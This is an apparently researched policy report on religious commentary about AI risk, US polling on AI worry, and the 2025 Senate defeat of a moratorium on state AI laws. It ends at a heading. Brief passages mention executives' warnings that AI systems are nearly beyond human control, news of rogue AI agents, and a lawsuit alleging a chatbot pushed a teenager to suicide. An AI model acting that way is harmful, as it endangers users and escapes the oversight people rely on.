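In September 2026, Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and other warnings from inside the AI industry prompted a wave of religious commentary. On 14 September, the Christian Broadcasting Network's *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (CBN News, 2026) said that AI executives all agreed the technology was developing dangerously fast. *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026), published two days later in the Catholic magazine *America*, pointed out that Leo had been talking about a pause long before the current alarm.

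On the same day, Russell Moore returned to the subject in Christianity Today with *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). He asked why nobody cared that the heads of the leading companies agreed their systems were almost beyond human control. Many writers on the populist right had concluded from the executives' bad character that the warnings were a fraud. Moore shared their low opinion of the executives but took the warnings seriously, which is a much better basis for an alliance with safety advocates.

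Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem*, describes a sermon on AI by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina with a congregation of about 150. Hutchinson warned that "AI wants to be God" and connected it with the end times. He said that his congregation's questions had prompted the sermon, and that in about 50 years of preaching he had not seen greater anxiety about anything, even war or the economy. His account suggests that some of the demand for such sermons came from churchgoers, without any handbook from a safety group.

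AI companies were also courting believers. Deseret News (2026) reported that Anthropic had met with religious leaders several times earlier in the year to discuss how its models could draw on their traditions. The newspaper also covered a Christian conference where Chloe Lubinski, a spiritual director at Anthropic, led a session on responding to AI with courage instead of fear.

In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026), the Catholic theologian Charles Camosy gave religious conservatives a reason to welcome such contacts. He argued that transhumanism has a foothold in Silicon Valley but that many people at the AI companies share the Church's "pro-human vision". If so, attacks on everyone in the industry would drive away potential allies. Companies whose staff share that vision would still face pressure to compete, though.

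### Believers who welcome AI or doubt the warnings

Many Christians want more AI. ChurchLeaders' *AI Conference Explores How Christians Can Shape the Future of Tech* reports that Pat Gelsinger, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, urged believers to "run to AI" and use it every day as a force for good. *Building hope in the age of AI*, an opinion piece in the evangelical magazine WORLD, praises tools that save small churches hours of work and leave more time for visiting the sick. Baggot himself advises a chatbot that answers questions about Catholicism. These people can favour strict rules for children's chatbots without wanting fewer or weaker models.

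Others distrust the predictions of doom. Gavin Merrifield, who heads the British group Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky. John Wyatt, a research scientist, called the threat of human extinction "overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of malicious people.

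In *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (The Christian Post, 2026), the commentator Robert Maginnis argued that the greatest near-term danger may be AI speeding up conflicts between nuclear powers, rather than machines turning against mankind. He pointed to proposals from American and Chinese experts to protect nuclear command systems from AI interference and set up a hotline for AI crises. Neither government had adopted them.

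## What surveys show about religious and conservative Americans

Polls are a better guide to what ordinary conservatives think about AI than pastors and radio hosts, who don't necessarily share their audiences' views. But polls are more useful on Republicans than on churchgoers, because national pollsters usually publish AI results by party, age and income, and not by denomination or church attendance. Party is a poor substitute for religion because, although most white evangelicals vote Republican, most Black Protestants vote Democratic, Catholics split fairly evenly, and many Republicans rarely go to church.

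Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason and make decisions, included spirituality in a study of who worries about AI. Only spirituality and being a woman noticeably predicted concern, and both effects were very small. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. The whole model explained 8% of the variation between people, so these traits poorly predict how worried someone is. The study is also weak evidence about the congregations that safety groups want to reach, because being spiritual is not the same as going to church.

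Pollsters measure general worry about AI, belief that it could cause a catastrophe, and support for particular laws. These are easy to confuse, but a parent who worries about chatbots may not expect extinction, and a voter can want a law against fake pornography without being especially worried about AI.

### General worry

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (question wording in Pew Research Center, 2025). In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

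After citing these figures, Transformer reported that many people in the safety movement have concluded that conservatives are ready to take up the issue and only need the right leader. The trend is less encouraging. Republicans used to be the more worried party, and the two were level in 2025 because the share of Republicans who were worried had fallen 9 points since 2023, while the share of Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

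Even when Republicans and Democrats are equally concerned about AI, they may not dislike it equally. Between 27 February and 3 March 2026, NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters whether they felt positive or negative about AI (The Washington Times, 2026). Republicans split evenly, 33% to 33%, while Democrats were negative by 56% to 20% (Allan Smith, *Poll*, NBC News, 2026).

The threat AI poses to jobs is a weaker way to appeal to Republican voters than populist politicians might hope. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, half of working Democrats said they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of working Republicans.

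### Belief in catastrophe

Quinnipiac University polled adults nationally in September 2026, when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. Two weeks earlier, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

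Far fewer voters say that AI is likely to cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said so in The Argument magazine's survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The summer's news may explain some of the difference between this figure and the 73%, but people can also reasonably be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Advocates who cite the 73% as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe are misreading it.

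Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more. Humans using AI to harm humanity was the choice of 52%, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The safety argument is mainly about the second danger. Most of the public is closer to the populist broadcasters, who look for human wrongdoers behind AI.

Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The conservative figure barely changed despite three years of warnings, including a good deal of outreach to conservatives since 2025. Nobody knows what it would have been without that outreach, though, and 44% is still a very large number of conservatives.

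### Salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, regardless of which side they take. The Argument's poll measured it by asking voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction.

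The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, and AI itself is a minor issue for most voters. A politician who ignores extinction risk therefore risks little at the next election, even in a district where most people would tell a pollster they are concerned about it.

The Institute for Family Studies, the conservative think tank where Michael Toscano works, reached a more hopeful conclusion in January 2026. Its poll of 6,200 voters found that 71% had a negative view of how AI will affect society, according to *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate* (2026), an article in the Christian conservative outlet The Washington Stand. The think tank's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* adds that voters are willing to vote against candidates because of their position on AI. But people who have just answered a string of questions about AI are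 thinking about it more than they will be when they vote, so the 6% is probably the better guide to their behaviour.

### Support for particular laws

Americans agree most about broad aims. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The share was similar in both parties. Hardly anyone would argue for the opposite, so this result is little guide to which laws people would accept. Quinnipiac asked a tougher question, which mentioned a drawback, and found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

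Few people want a complete halt to AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for its pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Support differs by party on some specific proposals. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked whether the government should formally review the most advanced models before companies release them widely. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported this.

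Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes research in which people backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The policies included stronger export controls on AI chips and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. This helps anyone trying to pass one of the six, but it also means that support for a safety law is not evidence that voters believe in the danger it is meant to prevent, or that they would support stricter measures later.

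Conservative pollsters have asked about federal preemption of state AI laws more than about any other proposal. On 18 June 2025 the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. In November the same organisations asked about adding a similar measure to a military spending bill. The institute's *Poll* reports that 57% opposed this and 19% favoured it. Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14% and Trump voters by 43% to 25%, with 32% of Trump voters unsure.

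The public is more divided about who should make the rules. In December 2025, Fox News found voters split among the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Only 11% chose the president, the option Bannon prefers.

It would be harder to win Republican support for an international agreement than for a domestic law. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. In 2025, Anderson and Bishop reported that 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI effectively. Yet in the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters, including a majority of Republicans, preferred developing AI carefully to racing ahead of countries like China. Many Republicans evidently want the United States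 both to develop AI carefully and to lead the world in it, and respondents to most polls don't have to choose between the two.

### How wording changes the result

The Institute for Family Studies openly opposes preemption, which is a reason to examine its polls closely. The June and November questions were worded fairly plainly, but they mentioned what preemption would take away and included no arguments for it. In both polls, opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

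In September 2025, between those two polls, the think tank asked voters whether Congress should prioritise laws that make AI chatbots safer for children or legislation to advance and subsidise the AI industry, citing preemption as an example of the latter. Voters preferred protecting children by nine to one. Institute for Family Studies (2026) lists all three surveys as evidence of "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption.

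Opinion can't plausibly have tripled in strength by September and fallen back by November, so the wording must account for most of the difference. The September question grouped preemption with industry subsidies and set both against children's safety. Someone who supported preemption could still want Congress to address children's safety first. The nine-to-one result is good evidence that voters care about children's safety, but it doesn't measure opposition to preemption.

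A sponsor's summary of a poll can also mislead. According to the highlights of the November poll, "majorities across parties" rejected preemption, but only 43% of Trump voters did. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) called partisan differences "negligible", a word that would not fit the 12-point gap on reviewing new models.

Neutral pollsters also find very different partisan gaps depending on the level of concern they count. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) counted everyone who considered AI at least "somewhat" risky for society and found almost no difference between Republicans (84%) and Democrats (85%). Two months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) counted only those who called the risks "very serious" and found a wide gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans saying so. Safety advocates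 could cite the first poll to argue that the issue is nonpartisan, while opponents could cite the second to call it a Democratic cause.

### Republican opinion after Trump's posts

By 14 September 2026, Trump had used social media to dismiss the warnings about AI. If Republicans followed him, polls from before and after that date should differ. The most similar questions in those polls are about the pace of development. YouGov (2026) found between 29 May and 1 June that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports figures of 54% and 76% from the AP-NORC poll of late September. Taken at face value, Republicans moved 12 points towards Trump's position and Democrats moved 5 points away from it.

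However, the two polls came from different organisations, and this seems to affect the results. Only 1% of YouGov's respondents said AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% of AP-NORC's. YouGov's own results also vary. Three weeks before its June poll, 71% of all Americans answered "too fast" to a similar question, but in June only Democrats reached that level.

The table puts party figures on worry and belief in date order.

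| Date | Source | Answer counted | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop for Pew | More concerned than excited | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| Feb–March 2026 | Smith for NBC News | Negative about AI | 33% | 56% | 23 |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 37% | 46% | 9 |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | Advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% | 5 |
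| July 2026 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | At least somewhat risky for society | 84% | 85% | 1 |
| 18–21 Sept 2026 | YouGov | Risks are very serious | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| 24–28 Sept 2026 | Labow for AP-NORC | Developing too fast | 54% | 76% | 22 |

The size of the gap between the parties seems to depend on the question at least as much as on the date. NBC found a 23-point gap six months before the first of Trump's posts. Every other gap in the table from before his posts is below 10 points, and both gaps from after them are above 20, so without the NBC poll the table would look like strong evidence that Trump split the parties.

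Earlier polling suggests that the president's position had only a weak effect on Trump voters. In November 2025, when the White House was backing preemption, they opposed it by 18 points, compared with a little over 20 points against the moratorium in June. However, the wording had changed, and many of those voters may not have known where the president stood.

Republicans may have become less worried more gradually. The 9-point fall Pew found came between its surveys of August 2023 and June 2025. In that time Trump returned to office and promised American dominance in AI. Trust in the government could explain part of the fall. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, and people who think their own side is in charge have less reason to worry.

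The polls therefore don't show whether the September posts changed Republicans' views at all. A majority of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast two weeks later, so the posts did not completely win over the party's voters. Only 31% of all adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but Democrats had not gained much from this. On AI, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

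## The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025

Voters opposed the moratorium by about three to one in June 2025. But few voters rank AI among their main concerns, and in the last week of that month the Senate still seemed likely to pass the moratorium. The version the House passed in May would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws, including existing ones, that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) describes the exceptions as narrow. States could have kept criminal penalties, laws that apply to everyone, and measures that make AI easier to adopt.

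Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Reason, a libertarian magazine, counted nearly 100, with almost 1,000 bills pending, in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Congress has often overridden state laws to replace them with a national standard, as it did for food labels in 1990. The moratorium would have overridden them without setting a national standard, which Congress had hardly ever done before, according to Obsolete.

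### How it got into the budget bill

The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. A year later Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised it at a hearing. House Republicans then added it to the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package that was Trump's main legislative priority.

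A House committee released the moratorium's text late on Sunday 11 May and started work on it that Tuesday, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). It approved the text the next day on a party-line vote. The full House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The bill was 940 pages long, and at least one member who voted for it did not know it contained the moratorium. Fortune (2025) reported that the Senate's procedural rules seemed likely to keep the moratorium out, which gave people who had noticed it a reason not to worry.

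Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote. A budget "reconciliation" bill needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars provisions that have too little to do with the federal budget. An official called the parliamentarian judges each provision. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed this test, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money for expanding broadband. The parliamentarian accepted it on 21 June, CFO Dive reported. Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist and a Senate aide for two decades before that, told Obsolete that the ruling shocked him and that he had not expected this fight so early.

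The rewriting also changed what the moratorium would do. Cruz's first version put states' shares of an existing $42.5 billion broadband fund at risk. After the parliamentarian reopened the question on 26 June, Cruz narrowed the text so that a state would risk its share only if it also took money from a new $500 million fund. A state could then have kept its AI laws by turning down the new money.

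Refusing the money would have been easier for rich states than for poor ones. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the larger fund, but Montana's came to 22% of its state budget and New York's to 0.3%. Obsolete expected a similar pattern with the new money. Supporters presented the moratorium as protection against California and New York, but those two states could best afford to refuse the money. Rural Republican states would have been under the most pressure to give up their own laws, and their officials later led much of the opposition.

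### The Republican opposition

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium. On 3 June she wrote that she would have voted against it had she known, and that she would do so when it came back from the Senate unless the moratorium was removed. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so her switch could have defeated it if everyone else voted as before.

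Greene also came closer to the safety argument than most other opponents of the moratorium did. She wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. In another post she said people had "no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. She concluded that states must stay free to legislate, and she proposed no limits on what companies may build.

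Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator, wrote to Cruz and the state's other US senator, John Cornyn, asking them to remove the provision. But she told Woolf that she wanted Texas to keep regulating the industry lightly. She also favoured a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce, according to the Associated Press's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state AI laws*.

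Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, organised the letter from 17 Republican governors. The governors praised the rest of the bill and defended laws such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people. Sanders told Adams (2025), in *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*, that "we simply cannot wait 10 years" to ban AI child pornography. By Obsolete's count, 40 state attorneys general from both parties had already objected. State legislators from all 50 states signed another letter, led by Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat.

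Josh Hawley was among the first senators to want the provision removed. His fellow Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed it. Paul and Hawley reportedly signed a letter from Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asking John Thune, the Republican leader, to take it out. A consultant who advised the opponents told Obsolete that Republican critics either disliked special treatment for large technology companies or cared about the powers of the states. With all 47 Democrats and their allies voting to remove the moratorium, the opponents needed four Republican votes.

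### The argument about a patchwork of laws

The moratorium's defenders said that states were creating a patchwork of rules that no company could sensibly follow. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related measures nationwide, according to R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' in 99-1 Senate vote*. At Cruz's hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. Defenders also argued that AI services are a matter for Congress because they cross state borders, and that time spent on compliance would help China. Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

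Obsolete's Garrison Lovely asked supporters of the moratorium to name two state laws with incompatible requirements. Neil Chilson, who ran AI policy at the pro-technology Abundance Institute, answered that state bills contained 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions make compliance more expensive but not impossible, and companies can usually follow the strictest rule that applies to them.

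This reply gives the moratorium's defenders a good argument for a national standard, because if companies follow the strictest state everywhere, California's legislature in effect makes policy for Texans, who have no vote there. But the moratorium didn't contain a national standard. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who promoted the moratorium in the House, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". Supporters replied that a pause would give Congress time to write the standard. Blackburn pointed out that Congress had already failed to pass laws on online privacy and on AI copies of performers, while states had passed such laws.

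Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic objected on similar grounds. He sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", because it would have stopped the states from acting when there was no national policy to fall back on.

### The five-year compromise

Blackburn asked Thune to remove the moratorium, but that same week she was privately offering Cruz a shorter one with exemptions, according to Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025). Nashville's music industry wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids imitating a musician's voice with AI without consent. She also hoped a deal would persuade Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on children's use of the internet.

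On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced an agreement. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that Blackburn said she was pleased and dropped her plan to strip the moratorium from the bill.

Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued in *The AI Moratorium* (2025), published at 9:55 that night, that the new text's exemptions would probably fail. A state law on the exempt list would have survived only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily have found that disproportionate. Companies could probably have sued, and the uncertainty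 alone would have led to years of litigation.

The compromise applied the same condition to "generally applicable" laws, which earlier drafts had exempted outright, so even a general data protection law might have had to pass the test. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text, saying that it simply added specific examples to an existing exemption. That explains the list of examples but does little to answer the worry about the condition attached to it.

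Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that advocacy groups took the analysis to the Senate's leaders on Monday. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit led by Brad Carson, told reporters that even the ELVIS Act was at risk. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, also rejected the deal and complained that the senators had not consulted it.

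### The last day

The populists started their own campaign on Monday morning. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, phoned Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon hesitated because Blackburn's agreement seemed to have settled the matter. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports that Davis called the compromise "actually worse than the original". Arnold and Bullock's reading supports Davis on the point about general laws.

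Bannon, Davis and their guests spent hours on air attacking what they called "AI amnesty". Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators. Bannon also called Blackburn, told her his audience loved her, and promised to support her if she withdrew from the deal.

At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on the show that Blackburn had withdrawn. She confirmed it two hours later, saying that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By 9 p.m. she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, had filed an amendment to delete the provision. Susan Collins of Maine, one of the more moderate Republicans, then backed the amendment.

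The moratorium's supporters still hoped for Trump's public support. Cruz said on the Senate floor that the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" in a private conversation. Republican lobbyists expected Trump to endorse it publicly at 1 a.m., which would have made it hard for wavering Republicans to vote against the moratorium, but he did not. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

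### How many senators were really against it

That evening, the moratorium's opponents had little more than a majority. By Nguyen's count, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul had brought them to 50 votes, one short of what they needed, because an amendment fails on a tie. Collins brought the total to 51, and Johnson, whom Nguyen's count leaves out, would have made it 52. Some of the other 48 Republicans may have disliked the moratorium, but few had committed to voting against it. As late as 10 p.m., Cruz told a reporter that "the night is young".

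Neil Chilson said the final tally came from Republican leaders trying to reunite their party before the vote on the whole bill. Once they knew they had lost, he said, they wanted everyone to vote for removal, 100 to 0, so that the result would not look like a real count. He called it "a really close win" for the opponents. Chilson had campaigned for the moratorium and had an interest in making its defeat look narrow, but the count earlier in the evening supports his account. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and opposed the moratorium, accepted Chilson's explanation. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, Mowshowitz (2025) adds that even the one dissenter, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, was voting against every amendment on principle.

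According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no tally, but Blackburn insisted on recording each senator's vote. This fits Chilson's account less well, though the leaders may have decided on unanimity only after that. Either way, Cruz voted to remove his own provision, so a vote for removal did not prove opposition to the idea.

Republican leaders had good reason to drop the moratorium quickly. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that deleting it removed a major obstacle for conservatives who were uneasy about voting for the main bill. The House also still had to pass that bill again, and Greene's vote was in doubt.

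### What caused the defeat

Republican staffers and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were responsible for the moratorium's defeat. The Future of Life Institute's Van Beek largely agreed, saying that events had gone "the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe". Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Bannon and Davis also had an obvious interest in taking the credit, and the lobbyists had an interest in blaming an opponent they could not have predicted.

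The size of the telephone campaign doesn't settle the question. Nine thousand contacts would average about 170 per Republican senator if all of them went to Republicans. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners had gathered far more names, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce AI Safety Laws*. The populists' advantage was that their callers were the Republican base. Blackburn was about to break a deal that the president reportedly liked, and *War Room* could promise her the backing of his most loyal supporters.

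The populists may have mattered even more in keeping Trump silent. Davis said he texted the president and urged the president's staff to stay out of the fight, against pressure from David Sacks and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) confirms that Trump never said anything specific about the moratorium in public, but only Davis's account connects this silence to his messages. Trump also wanted his bill passed by 4 July, which was reason enough to avoid a quarrel over one small part of it.

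But the populists could succeed in a day only because others had been working for weeks. Concern for states' rights explains why so many Republican officials opposed a measure that the White House supported. The governors and attorneys general showed senators that they could oppose it and still be loyal to Trump and support his bill. The same concern explains Blackburn's conduct less well, because on Sunday she had agreed to suspend much of the states' power over AI for five years.

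Child safety and the interests of Nashville's music industry explain both the terms Senator Marsha Blackburn accepted and her reversal when those terms looked worthless. The music industry's interest was narrow, but it gave Blackburn, whose vote turned out to be decisive, a specific law to protect. Child safety had much broader appeal and was central for Paxton, Sanders and the parents who wrote to Congress. Megan Garcia of Florida, who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to suicide, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Child safety probably explains more of the opposition than any other cause, because it gave state officials, populists and many Democrats the same reason to object.

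AI safety groups helped bring these people together. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran the petition with Public Citizen and another group, and held a press conference where Republican legislators from six states spoke against the moratorium, according to its *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*. ARI and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also helped organise the legislators' letter from all 50 states. Transformer credits ARI, Encode and the Institute for Law & AI with work that may have changed Blackburn's mind.

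The legal analysis was probably the clearest contribution. It gave Blackburn a reason to withdraw that didn't require a change of principles, and it appeared hours before Davis called Bannon. She later told the Senate that there were "problems with the language" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Her statement fits the analysts' account at least as well as Bannon's. The two accounts are compatible, because she needed both a defect to point to and support from her own side when she did.

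The safety groups' main concession for this success was to stay silent about their central concern, catastrophic risk. In public, Carson listed transparency rules, protection for young people and the rights of artists. Mowshowitz found that hardly anyone in the debate had publicly mentioned catastrophic risk, and that no side had offered a long-term plan for governing AI. Mowshowitz considered this acceptable for a campaign against a bill. Opponents of a bill can vote together for different reasons, but people who want to pass a law have to agree on what it should do.

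The groups did gain something that matters for catastrophic risk, because states kept the power to regulate the most advanced models. In June, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, which would require developers of powerful models to test them for safety. The consultant who spoke to Obsolete said that by putting the moratorium in Trump's bill, companies had also made it awkward for national Democrats to oppose state AI laws, as Nancy Pelosi had done in California the year before.

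Transformer judged the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and thought a moratorium aimed only at laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. The compromise is good evidence for this view. Blackburn accepted it without an exemption for safety tests on advanced models, and withdrew her support only after learning that it might not protect children and musicians. Some Republicans would still have objected on behalf of the states, but the moratorium's opponents had no votes to spare. Cruz and his House allies were soon planning another attempt at preemption, and they knew which exemptions might win Blackburn's support.

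## Republican state officials against preemption since November 2025

On 17 November 2025, less than five months after the Senate removed the moratorium, House majority leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders in Congress were seeking support for a new ban on enforcing state AI laws. They wanted to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that members often use to carry unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Trump had stayed silent in public about the July moratorium but endorsed the new plan the next evening. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, quotes his demand for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

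Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill in early December, conceding that the bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to the same mix of child-safety groups, safety advocates, Bannon's populists and the Sanders left that had fought the moratorium. This time they won even though the president openly opposed them.

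Still, the result is weaker evidence of Republican resistance than it looks. Unlike the moratorium, which was part of a budget bill, this measure needed 60 votes in the Senate, as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out at the time. Democrats could therefore have blocked it without Republican help, though only by holding up the defence bill. Scalise also backed down before a vote, so no Republican had to choose publicly between Trump and the states.

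Transformer also predicted that the industry would have to offer real federal rules next time. Such an offer would be a harder test for the coalition, because its members had agreed only on what to oppose.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump then signed an executive order without waiting for Congress. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, which stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this point within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

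A president can put pressure on states, and Trump chose to do so with lawsuits and federal funding. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, as Ted Cruz had tried to do in June. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House promised to spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. The promise addressed the most common Republican objection to the moratorium.

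Broadband Breakfast reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. ABC News overlooked the Justice Department's suit when it found no sign by mid-June that the administration had taken a state to court or withheld any money. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's Democratic governor signed a weaker replacement. The suits may have hastened this, but they were probably not the only cause, since legislators had already amended the law once.

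Federal agencies also moved towards preempting state AI laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. A similar move by the Federal Communications Commission drew objections from the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia. Only two were Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Republican officials found it easier to criticise a preemption clause in a bill than to oppose Trump's agencies.

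ABC News reports that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans wrote some of them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the plan to put preemption in the defence bill, and in December 2025 he proposed an "AI bill of rights" for the state.

### Utah's failed bills

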